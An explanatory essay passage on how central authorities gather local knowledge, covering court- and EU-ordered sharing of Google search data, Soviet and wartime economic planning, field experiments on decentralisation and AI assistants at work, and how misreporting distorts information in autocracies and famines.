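Courts and regulators in the United States and Europe have ordered Google to share data with its rivals. In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, describes the final judgment, which runs for six years. Google must give qualified competitors data from its index of the web and records of how people use its search engine. It must also license its search results to them, but they can use these for only 40% of their queries in the first year, and that limit is due to fall over time. The licensed results should let a small engine offer decent results while it builds its own.

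The judgment limits Google's default contracts to one year but lets Google keep paying for them, and the court accepted that no rival could outbid it. Given what Allcott and colleagues found, this is a serious weakness, because a rival that improved its results would gain little market share if people still never saw it. Sharma thinks the order could work if its details are right, but expects the contract limits to achieve little and so places more hope in the shared data and results.

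A technical committee oversees the sharing. In November 2026 it told the judge that Google could give search results to AI companies while blocking them from using the results for "grounding", according to Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026). Grounding means basing a chatbot's answers on what it finds in a search.

The order could still change, because both sides have appealed. Google argues that it earned its position. In January 2026 it asked to delay the data sharing, saying it could never recover trade secrets once rivals had them, according to PC Gamer's *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to*. The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The court has not yet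 heard the case but has scheduled the hearing for January, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

### What Europe will make Google share

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share search data, and Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but hardly anyone wanted it. To protect privacy, Google left out any query unless at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) estimates that this removed more than 99% of distinct queries and 42% of all searches. The 42% figure roughly indicates how much of Google's traffic comes from rare queries. It is lower than the 74% at Cliqz, as expected for a much larger engine, but still large.

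On 16 July 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision setting out what Google must provide. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes the old dataset and the new rules.

| | Google's dataset from 2024 | The Commission's rules of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a query's popularity | 30 people typed the whole query | 50 people used each word in it |
| How fresh the data are | 4.5 months old on average | Daily records, at least a week old |
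| Location of the searcher | Country | Region, if enough users share it |
| What users did with results | Clicks only | Clicks and rough time spent |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| AI chatbots with search | Excluded | Eligible |

Changing the popularity test from whole queries to individual words affects rare queries most. The old rule would include "grand prix attack" in the data only if 30 people had typed that phrase, whereas the new rule can include it even if only one person has, because each word is common. Google will still remove queries with obscure part numbers, unusual misspellings or the full names of little-known people. It will also remove the longest 5% of queries in each language. In English, the limit will be somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.

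Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* concludes that the rules will eliminate rare queries. This is too strong, since the same analysis accepts that a unique combination of common words can get through. Desfontaines, who worked on the rules as a paid adviser to the Commission, says many of the queries removed for containing rare words will be harmless, such as typing mistakes, but he doesn't estimate what proportion of rare queries will survive. Rivals that pass an audit can buy a 5% sample to check this proportion. Google says on its page for applicants that samples are available from 16 November 2026.

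The proportion matters because the most useful queries are often the most revealing. Google hired outside teams, including Woodway Assurance (2026), to test the Commission's method. Woodway's testers collected public information about 98,501 people and tried to find their searches. They succeeded with about 93 people (0.094%), spending an average of three hours and €105 per person. Woodway concluded that the data could count as anonymous if the Commission first closed certain gaps. Stricter filters would protect more people but would probably also remove more rare queries. The sceptics at the International Center for Law & Economics had already argued, in *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), that removing such queries makes the data less valuable, and that the Commission should require evidence that each type of data would improve rivals' results.

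Data protection authorities could also intervene. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* points out that the law is unclear about what happens if one of them finds the safeguards inadequate even though Google and its rivals have followed them exactly.

Even with generous filters, rivals won't get everything Google has. The rules exclude users' search histories and allow at most three successive queries by the same person to be linked, so rivals will miss much of the personal information that helped Yahoo learn faster. The minimum delay of a week makes the data less useful for breaking news. Applicants also need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of business there or €50 million in investment. This excludes the smallest newcomers, which would gain the most if the benefit of data grows logarithmically. Google must base its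 price on the cost of sharing the data. That keeps the data affordable, but Wolters Kluwer notes that it leaves Google with little to gain from sharing and gives it a reason to delay or supply less useful data.

### How to judge whether sharing works

Google must begin sharing search data in Europe in January 2027, according to *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data* (Pala, 2026). Market shares will be a poor measure of the policy's effects. They could stay the same because the data are of little use, because the filters removed the most valuable queries, or because people never try the improved engines. They could also change for unrelated reasons, such as a new default on a popular phone or a shift from search engines to chatbots.

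Repeating the Cliqz experiment would be more informative. An engine that receives Google's data could run the same algorithm with and without the data, then ask people to rate both sets of results without telling them which was which. Better results for rare queries but not popular ones would support Klein and colleagues. Little improvement on either would support Varian, provided enough rare queries had survived the filters. In a second experiment, researchers could pay people to use the improved engine for two weeks and see how many kept using it afterwards.

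Neither test would show whether data sharing prevents a market from tipping. Researchers would need to look at investment to learn that. If Prüfer and Schottmüller are right, new search engines should find it easier to raise money once they know they will have the data, and Google should spend more on improving its own results. These effects could take years to appear, and investors may hold back while the American appeal is undecided.

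## How well planners and head offices have used local knowledge

A search engine records a click automatically, but planners and head offices have to learn much of what they need from people at work. When Mises, Lange and Hayek argued about whether a central planner could gather this knowledge, they had little evidence. Evidence now comes from the Soviet Union, which tried to do so across a whole economy for about sixty years, and from smaller but much more precise tests that economists have run on officials, factories and shops.

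### Balancing steel and coal

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, relied mainly on a method called material balances. For each important product, its officials listed where the year's supply would come from (production, stocks and imports) and who would use it. They then adjusted the figures until supply and use matched.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and coal. Each tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal uses up 0.1 tonnes of steel in rails and machinery. The planners also want 80 tonnes of steel for housing and 100 tonnes of coal for heating.

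| | Steelworks use | Mines use | Left for housing and heating | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (tonnes) | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Coal (tonnes) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Now the army asks for 9 tonnes of steel for tanks. If the planners raise the steel target to 109, the steelworks need another 9 tonnes of coal. The mines need another 0.9 tonnes of steel to dig that coal, and making that steel takes another 0.9 tonnes of coal, and so on. The plan balances again only when steel output reaches 110 tonnes and coal output 210. A planner who stopped after raising each target by 9 would leave somebody 0.9 tonnes short of steel.

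With two products this takes a few minutes. But real steelworks also need ore, electricity, firebricks and railway wagons, and their suppliers need hundreds of other things. In its later decades Gosplan balanced roughly 2,000 groups of products, while other agencies handled thousands more. The economist Herbert Levine described in 1959 how planners avoided the long chains of revisions by telling factories to use less steel per machine, running down stocks, or cutting supplies to low-priority industries. In the example, they could give housing 71 tonnes of steel instead of 80 and leave every other figure alone.

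Soviet central planning worked tolerably for whatever the leadership cared about most, at the expense of consumers. A plan could match the total supply of steel pipe to total demand and still send a factory the wrong diameter. Hayek had objected to planning from statistics because they hide such differences. Factories employed fixers, known as *tolkachi* or "pushers", who travelled around the country swapping materials they had for materials they lacked. The plan therefore depended on people using local knowledge to make trades that the planners had not arranged.

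For decades, Soviet planning looked successful to many outsiders. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights*, recall that Paul Samuelson, in the 1973 edition of his economics textbook, expected Soviet income per person to match America's by about 1990. But Soviet growth slowed and the system collapsed. It is hard to say how much a lack of local knowledge contributed, because the country also had heavy military spending, weak incentives and managers who misreported their output.

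### A better method and a network that nobody built

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a much better way to plan in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. In one of his examples, a workshop makes a product from two different parts and needs equal numbers of each. The workshop has three kinds of machine:

| | First part, if it makes nothing else | Second part, if it makes nothing else |
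|---|---|---|
| Each of 3 milling machines | 10 a day | 20 a day |
| Each of 3 turret lathes | 20 a day | 30 a day |
| 1 automatic lathe | 30 a day | 80 a day |

If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the workshop turns out 77 complete sets a day. Kantorovich's method raises this to 86. Making one of the first part on a turret lathe takes time that could have produced 1.5 of the second, compared with 2 on a milling machine and 2.7 on the automatic lathe. So the turret lathes should make only the first part and the automatic lathe only the second, while the milling machines spend eight-ninths of their time on the first.

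The method also produces shadow prices, which measure how much one more unit of a resource would add to output. Another turret lathe would add about 13 sets a day, and another milling machine about 7. Lange would recommend shadow prices to planners in the 1960s. A railway-carriage works in Leningrad used Kantorovich's methods to waste less sheet steel, and reportedly got into trouble because it could no longer deliver its quota of scrap. Many Soviet economists distrusted his work because they held that value came from labour, and shadow prices looked too much like market prices. He wrote a book on planning in 1942 but couldn't publish it until 1959. He shared a Nobel prize for this work in 1975.

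Planning a whole economy this way is a far bigger calculation. In a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calculated that if a computer needs one second to plan the output of 12 million products, the standard methods would take about 1,000 years to find an exact plan that also distinguishes a thousand combinations of place and date. Planners can work much faster if they accept an approximate plan and exploit the fact that most products need only a few others as direct inputs. They would still need to find out how many parts each lathe can make, which a foreman in the workshop knows. Shalizi adds that citizens would have to agree on what the plan should maximise.

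Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted computers to collect the data as well as do the calculations. From 1962 he promoted a national network, later called OGAS, with a main centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones. He warned that without it, planning paperwork would occupy the entire adult population by 1980. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), describes how rivalries between ministries hindered the plan. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, didn't want a rival body, the Central Statistical Administration, to control the network. In October 1970 the Politburo approved only a much weaker version. Ministries then built hundreds of separate computer systems, many of which couldn't exchange data.

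The Soviet leadership never tried to plan the economy with computers, so the failure of OGAS is poor evidence that it can't be done. The failure does suggest that a government may be unable to pool the information its departments hold, since each department gains influence from controlling its share.

### Planning for a war

Market economies have also planned centrally, most ambitiously during the Second World War. American officials began by rating military orders by urgency, and firms with higher-rated orders could buy materials first. But the armed forces gave so many orders the top rating that it came to mean little. In 1943 the War Production Board switched to the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Contractors reported how much metal each weapon would take. The board then divided the expected supply among the army, the navy and other agencies,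 which passed their shares down to contractors, who passed them on to suppliers. Almost every weapon needed at least one of the three metals, so the board could keep total orders within what industry could produce without planning the supply of bolts or tyres.

Good national statistics helped too. In 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan used estimates of national income to show that the military wanted more than the country could produce, which no factory manager could have discovered from his own order book. After a bitter argument, the military cut its target for 1943 from about $93 billion to $80 billion.

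American factories built roughly 300,000 aircraft during the war, so the planning worked in some sense. But the planners had an easier job than Gosplan. Most people agreed on the aim, and the government was the main customer and wanted long runs of a few standard products. Private firms still hired workers and organised production, and they had prewar prices to work from. Citizens put up with rationing because they expected it to end. Even so, the economic historian Alexander Field calculates that productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1945. This shows that a centre can redirect an economy towards an urgent goal, which is easier than finding out what millions of people want in peacetime.

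### Tests of what people on the spot know

Whole economies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the value of local knowledge. Huang and colleagues looked for its effect within China by studying which state-owned firms governments handed down to a lower level, for example from a province to a city. Hayek's argument implies that if officials know less about distant firms, they should hand over those firms first.

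The study covers 17,546 firms from 1998 to 2007, of which 1,516 moved down. An increase of one standard deviation in distance (measured on a logarithmic scale) raised a firm's chance of moving down by 1.3 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 2% of firms moved in a typical year. Distance mattered more where communication was expensive and where firms in the same industry performed very differently, so officials could learn little about a particular firm from its industry. It mattered much less for strategic industries under the central government, apparently because the central government cared more about control.

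Whatever put a firm far from its overseers might also have made officials want to give it up. Huang and colleagues checked this using firms that China had moved inland in the 1960s and 1970s for fear of war, and found a similar pattern. They also considered whether officials kept nearby firms because those were easier to exploit for private gain, but the link between distance and handing firms over was no stronger where there was more to take. The study shows how governments behaved but doesn't measure whether the firms did better afterwards. The firms remained state-owned, so authority moved to a nearer official, not to the factory manager.

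In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat measured the performance of 600 officials in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought everyday supplies such as paper and printer toner for government offices. Auditors normally had to approve the purchases. The researchers randomly gave some officials more cash to spend without prior approval and limited the paperwork that auditors could demand. These officials paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality. Performance bonuses for other officials had little effect on average.

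The officers presumably knew more about local shops than the auditors did, but this doesn't fully explain the result. The savings were largest where auditors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. The experiment worked there partly because it limited the auditors' ability to obstruct the officers. Where auditors were prompt, autonomy helped less and bonuses helped more.

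*Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring knowledge itself. Paraguay's agriculture ministry had about 200 agents who visited farmers to give advice. In 2014 the government began giving them phones that let their supervisors see where they were. It couldn't afford phones for everyone, so the researchers asked each supervisor which agents should get one. They ignored the answers and distributed the phones at random, so that they could compare the agents the supervisors picked with those they didn't.

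Giving agents phones raised the share of farmers they had visited in the past week by an average of 6 percentage points, or 22%. The share rose by 15.4 points among agents the supervisors had picked and fell by 3.6 points among the rest, though that fall was too small to distinguish from zero. The supervisors evidently knew which agents were slacking and would respond to being watched. The ministry could not easily have made the same choices from its files, because agents' sex, personality, test scores and similar details explained little of whom the supervisors picked.

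Yet the ministry might not have needed to copy it. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated what would happen if the centre used the experiment's results to predict which kinds of agent responded best to phones:

| How the ministry chooses agents | Share of agents who get phones | Rise in farm visits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75% | 4.8 points |
| Supervisors choose | 75% | 7.7 points |
| Centre uses the experiment's results | 70% | 9.0 points |

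So the centre could match or beat the supervisors without learning what they knew, by running a trial that produced different knowledge. This challenges the view of Hayek's followers, but the bottom row is an estimate from a statistical model of a small workforce. The trial also answered one narrow question with an outcome that was easy to measure. A ministry can't run a trial for every decision, and a trial's results may not hold once conditions change.

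*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compared manufacturers that had given their plant managers more or less freedom before conditions changed suddenly in the recession of 2008 and 2009. In interviews in 2006, plant managers in ten rich countries had said how much they could invest without permission and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. A separate census survey covered thousands of American plants.

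The 2017 draft of the study reports that, in the international sample, sales in industries where exports fell shrank by 8.2% a year at decentralised firms and 11.8% at centralised ones. Where exports held up, there was almost no difference. The American plants showed a similar gap. Decentralised firms in badly hit industries also did better on productivity and were less likely to go bankrupt, so they weren't just protecting sales by letting costs rise.

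Aghion and colleagues think that local managers did better because they could react faster in a turbulent market. Decentralised firms had an advantage in industries where plants dropped many old products and introduced many new ones during the recession. They had little advantage in equally deep slumps without this turnover. The firms' structures were not assigned at random, so well-run firms might have chosen to decentralise. But the pattern was absent before the crisis, which makes that explanation less likely. Aghion and colleagues also accept in the published version that decentralisation is the wrong choice in many environments. Their findings fit Hayek's view that local knowledge is most useful when things change.

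### Where head office did better

Retailers have had more success with central control, partly because so much of their work repeats. Mrs. Fields, for example, planned each store's baking from head office with software that Tom Richman described in *Inc.* magazine in 1987. Each morning the manager entered the day of the week and the type of day, such as an ordinary day, a school day or a holiday. The program compared this with past sales and produced an hourly schedule for mixing and baking, which it revised as the day's sales came in. It could also suggest calling in extra staff, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. The system used only the local knowledge that the manager could fit into a few standard answers, so the opening of a school fair might be entered as "other".

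Walmart went further because it had far more products to manage. From 1987 it linked its stores to headquarters in Arkansas by satellite, and in 1991 it introduced Retail Link, a system that generated orders for each store and shared sales figures with suppliers. Suppose a store sells 12 packs of nappies a day and a delivery takes three days. The computer might order more when stock falls to 50 packs, enough to cover expected sales of 36 before the delivery arrives, with 14 spare. A clerk could do this calculation for nappies, but could hardly repeat it every night for tens of thousands of products.

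Headquarters could also learn things that no single store knew. Before Hurricane Frances reached Florida in 2004, Walmart's analysts looked at what people had bought before an earlier storm. According to the *New York Times*, sales of strawberry Pop-Tarts had risen to about seven times their normal rate. The company therefore sent lorryloads of them to stores in the hurricane's path, where a manager who had never been through one could not have known to order them.

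When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, Walmart's chief executive, Lee Scott, told his managers that many of them would have to "make decisions above your level". In Waveland, Mississippi, according to the economist Steven Horwitz's *Wal-Mart to the Rescue* (2009), an assistant manager drove a bulldozer through her ruined store to salvage supplies for her neighbours. She also broke into its pharmacy to get medicine for the hospital. Central data helped Walmart prepare for a storm like the last one, but headquarters couldn't see inside a flooded building, so the company benefited from being able to shift decisions to local managers.

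Much of the decline of small shops came before Walmart had its satellite network, so the company's computers can explain only part of it. Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that small independent firms' share of American retail sales fell from 70% in 1948 to 39% in 1997. According to studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, shops with a single location already had only about half of sales by 1977, a decade before the network. Cars, motorways and bulk buying must explain much of the earlier decline.

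Research on hiring compares central and local judgement more directly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used an online test to rate applicants for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising), but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The firms struggled to keep staff. They trained new workers for weeks, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

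Firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers compare about 266,000 hires with and without it. With the test, workers stayed about 25% longer. If a manager's rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher, the workers she hired left 6% to 7% sooner. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Those rated green or yellow who had lost out to an applicant rated red stayed 12% to 14% longer than that applicant did. In the firms that recorded output, workers hired as exceptions did not seem to work any faster either.

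Managers who had met the applicants must have known things the test didn't measure, but they apparently lost more through bias or overconfidence than they gained from this knowledge. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some of the apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. They reduced this problem by comparing managers who worked at the same location and had similar applicants. The jobs also consisted of one task done alone, and the managers were recruiters who generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A head chef hiring someone to work beside her every night may well judge applicants better and have more reason to choose carefully.

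The hiring managers and the Paraguayan supervisors both had private knowledge about workers. The supervisors' choices were clearly better than random selection, but the hiring managers got worse results when they departed from a good test. In both cases the centre did best with statistics on a question that came up repeatedly and had an outcome it could count. Such statistics don't help much with a one-off problem like a flooded shop.

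### Why computers can push decisions either way

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) argues that whether new technology favours head office depends on whether it makes it easier to communicate or to look up information. A century ago an ambassador might have to decide on war or peace, because asking his government took too long. Faster communication moved those decisions back to the capital. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because they can look up the information themselves.

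In the theory behind this, people at the bottom of a hierarchy learn to handle common problems and refer unusual ones upwards. Suppose a factory faces a certain kind of problem five times a year. The plant manager could spend £200 a year learning to deal with it, or £250 asking head office at £50 each time, so she learns. If a new communication system cuts the cost of asking to £20 each time, the yearly total falls to £100 and the decision moves up to head office. If new software then puts the relevant facts on her screen and cuts the cost of learning to £80 a year, the decision moves back to her.

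Bloom and colleagues studied about 950 manufacturing plants in America and Europe. Plant managers had more freedom over investment, hiring and new products if their company used software that brings its orders, stocks and accounts into one database. Workers had more control over their own tasks if they had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools. Both groups had less of this autonomy in plants with internal communication networks.

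Firms that trust their managers may also be more willing to buy them software, so the researchers looked for differences that had little to do with trust. SAP leads the market for software that combines a company's records, and plants closer to its headquarters in Walldorf, Germany, were more likely to have such software. Telephone regulation also made networks more expensive in some countries than in others. Using these differences strengthened the results. The first finding is still a little surprising, since head office can read the shared database too. A company with more suspicious owners might use the same software to watch its plant managers more closely.

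AI reduces both costs. Head office can use it to digest thousands of branch reports, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, and a branch manager can use it to answer questions she would once have sent to head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's main historical examples of centralisation, Mrs. Fields and Walmart, used earlier technology, so we can't tell from them which effect of AI will be stronger. Asking firms Bloom and colleagues' questions about who can approve an investment or a new employee would be a good way to find out.

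### Copying the best agents

AI can also spread what a firm's best workers know. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 technical support agents who worked by online chat for a software company. Developers trained an AI assistant on past conversations, with labels showing which came from the best performers. During chats, the assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore.

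The company introduced the assistant to different teams at different times. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled resolved about 30% more. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. Their messages also became more like those of the best agents, which is consistent with the assistant passing on good practice. Agents who had used it continued to work faster when the system broke down, so they had retained some of the knowledge.

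This is good evidence that a firm can codify know-how its experts never wrote down. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which few agents had seen often but which still appeared in the training data. It helped less with very rare ones. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little, perhaps because they followed suggestions that were worse than their own ideas.

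Customers asked to speak to a manager less often, so in that respect decisions moved down to junior agents, who had become more like Bloom and colleagues' nurse. But the company also gained power over its best workers. It didn't pay them extra for the conversations that trained the assistant, and it could now give much of their skill to a new recruit. If the best workers have less reason to work out good answers, there will eventually be fewer to train the assistant on.

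## Whether accurate information reaches the centre

The software company's AI assistant learned from chats in which agents were trying to help customers, not to train a machine. Records become less reliable when the people who produce them know that someone will judge them by the results. If a café chain starts paying its managers a bonus for throwing away less food, one manager might bake so few croissants that the shelf is empty by eleven, and another might bin her leftovers without recording them. The waste figures would improve in both cafés, but head office would learn less from them than it did before the bonus. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

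Reporting bad figures can be far more dangerous for a government official than for a café manager, who may lose her bonus. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* opens with the Soviet census of 1937, after which the officials who ran it lost their lives. They had counted millions fewer people than Stalin had led the country to expect, partly because so many had died in the famine a few years earlier. The next census, in 1939, reported a more acceptable 170 million.

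### Applause that a ruler cannot trust

People who fear a ruler hide the truth from him, a problem that economists call the dictator's dilemma. Wintrobe (1998) illustrates it in *The Dictator's Dilemma* with the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner. Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music. A ruler who can command praise can't find out whether people mean it. Wintrobe (2001) adds that, because of this insecurity, repression alone is not enough to keep a ruler in power.

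In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu was visibly astonished when a crowd his own party had assembled in Bucharest jeered his speech. He was dead within four days. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) begin *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* with this scene, then ask whether repression makes rulers less secure. A ruler with a large secret police can put down a revolt more easily, but he is less likely to know when one is coming.

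As a numerical example of their model, suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one gets them only if people are frightened enough. The opposition sees the same crowd as the ruler and rebels if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular. A revolt succeeds if he is unpopular and hasn't called out the troops. The table shows what happens when the crowd cheers.

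| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of calling out troops, as a share of the value of power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 87% | 90% | No revolt, no troops |
| Medium | 50% | 57% | 60% | Ruler takes a chance, and falls 43% of the time |
| High | 90% | 43% | 20% | Ruler always calls out troops, often needlessly |

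The dilemma arises only in the last two rows. With little repression, both sides believe the cheers, so nobody rebels. In the middle row, the ruler is in Ceauşescu's position. In the bottom row, he learns almost nothing from the crowd but survives because troops are cheap. Extreme repression can therefore leave a ruler both ignorant and safe, which one wouldn't expect from Wintrobe's argument.

Less repression wouldn't necessarily help the ruler either. An unpopular ruler would hear jeers more often and be badly prepared to deal with the people jeering. Gehlbach and colleagues show that a partly free election can ease the problem. If the ruler allows just enough competition to make a victory believable, the opposition stays at home after he wins, even though he sometimes wins by fraud. The election changes what his opponents believe, but he may not learn much from it.

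### Growth on paper and lights at night

Lying is hard to measure directly because the liars produce the statistics. Martinez (2022) instead compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night. Places generally get brighter as they get richer, and a finance ministry can't easily alter an American satellite's readings. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and uses ratings from Freedom House, an American research group, to measure how free each one was.

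The same increase in night-time light corresponded to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The estimates imply that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%. A country that overstated its growth this much every year for twenty years would report an economy about 15% larger than its real one.

The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences that might lead autocracies to use less light for each unit of output, such as having different industries or fewer homes with electricity. More convincingly, a 2018 draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* reports that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become too rich for certain kinds of foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate at those times, but there is no obvious reason for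 the relationship between output and light to change.

These are published figures, though, and a ruler may have more accurate ones in private. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because its GDP figures were "man-made". So the night lights are good evidence that autocracies mislead other people, but weaker evidence that their leaders are misled.

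### Complaints that stopped at the prefecture

Leaked emails provide better evidence on what superiors learn. In December 2014 someone published the emails of a propaganda department in a Chinese prefecture, the level of government below a province. The department's job included reading local people's online complaints and reporting them upwards. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, compared the reports it sent to the province with those it kept for its own officials.

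From January to November 2014, the department listed 1,412 complaints as important and sent 590 of them (42%) to the province. It was less likely to forward accusations of wrongdoing by the prefecture's own government than complaints about matters such as schools or pollution. It was also less likely to forward accusations against counties whose leaders came from the same place as the prefecture's leaders, or had worked with them, than accusations against counties without such connections.

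The officials seldom needed to invent anything, because leaving out some complaints could give the province a false impression of who was corrupt even if every complaint it received was genuine. Pan and Chen point out that omission is also harder to punish than a forged statistic, since the department was sending regular reports as the rules required. The department had a strong reason to be selective, because the prefecture's party leaders controlled its officials' promotions.

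The province may have learned more by telephone or in meetings, which the emails don't cover, and one prefecture can't represent all of China. But Pan and Chen sampled 54 other prefectures and found that leaders in 45 of them had similar career incentives, with more to gain from promotion than their provincial superiors had.

Most of the complaints stayed online, on sites that the prefecture had no power to censor. Anyone in the provincial capital could have read them, but would have had to search for them. Another team estimated that identifying the strikes in three years of related posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, would take 2,080 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

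### Why some autocrats put up with critics

A ruler can learn from newspapers what his officials leave out of their reports. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin used this to explain why some dictators allow fairly free media. A ruler who depends on taxes needs a working economy, so he needs to know which officials are incompetent or corrupt. But a newspaper that exposes a bad governor also shows readers that other people are angry, which may help them organise against the ruler. A ruler with plenty of oil can pay his soldiers even if his governors are bad, so he has less reason to accept the same risk.

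They found that larger oil reserves went with less media freedom across many countries and years, especially in less democratic countries. Oil might affect the press in other ways, for example by letting a government buy up newspapers, so the finding supports their explanation without proving it. It still suggests that a ruler's ignorance is partly a choice, since he could learn more by letting his subjects learn more too.

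Complaint websites are meant to let citizens report local officials without inviting them to discuss the government. The leaked emails show one weakness of this arrangement, since the reports still pass through people with something to hide. A newspaper that the prefecture doesn't own can get information to the province without the prefecture's permission.

### A quota two years out of date

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961. The countryside as a whole had enough to eat, but the food was in the wrong places. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the rural population still had about 2,300 calories a day per person, nearly three times what they think was necessary to prevent mass starvation. More people died in provinces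 that grew more grain per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years.

The researchers' explanation is that the state fixed each region's quota before it knew the harvest. Officials often took more than a year to measure a crop, so they based quotas on figures at least two years old and assumed that growth would continue. The state aimed to take whatever a region produced beyond its needs, so it took a larger share from productive regions. Meng and colleagues illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of food. The state takes 106 tonnes from the first region and 29 from the second, and sends the grain to the city.

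| | Normal harvest | Left after quota | Harvest down 20% | Left after quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive region | 250 | 144 | 200 | 94 |
| Poorer region | 170 | 141 | 136 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 134 | 0 | 134 |

In the bad year the country has about 336 tonnes and needs 300, yet people starve in the region with the best land. A government that could adjust its quotas after the harvest would have fed everyone.

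Meng and colleagues tested this on 19 provinces by estimating how far each harvest fell short of what planners would have expected. Deaths rose with the shortfall. They conclude that the rigid quotas explain 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes, such as the policies of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation. The estimate includes deaths from both late relief and excessive quotas, because the data don't distinguish between the two.

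Official harvest figures from those years are suspect, so the researchers reconstructed harvests from weather, land and population. They also used the 1990 census to see how many people born around the famine had survived in each county. Both methods showed the same pattern.

Poor roads, a shortage of statisticians and distrust all help to explain the rigidity. Village leaders had reason to understate a harvest to keep more grain, and to exaggerate it to win promotion. Setting quotas without using their reports gives them less reason to lie, but it also discards accurate reports. This is another form of the dictator's dilemma. Recalculating the quotas by computer every night would not have helped while the harvest figures were still two years old.

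Some bad news did reach the centre. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders that famine was possible. Mao dismissed him, and the state took a larger share of that autumn's harvest than it had the year before. After the famine the government kept fixed quotas but cut them sharply, to around 10% of production by 1965, which left a wider margin for error when its information was poor.

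### When the ruler knows

The famine in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933 is the best counterexample to the idea that ignorance causes such disasters. Acemoglu cites it in his Project Syndicate essay as a misuse of good information, and thinks Stalin may have wanted to devastate Ukraine. On this view, better statistics would have made the famine worse, because Stalin's officials could have used them to find more grain.

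Meng and colleagues suggest, as a topic for research rather than a finding, that the Soviet famine may have been more like the Chinese one. By a conservative estimate, even rural Ukraine kept enough grain in the worst year for about 1,700 calories per person a day, and productive regions again suffered most. Nancy Qian, one of the three, later studied the Soviet famine with Andrei Markevich and Natalya Naumenko in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932–33*. They found that areas with more ethnic Ukrainians, inside and outside Ukraine, had higher death rates than otherwise similar areas, and that the state took more grain from them. Late harvest figures can't easily explain these differences.

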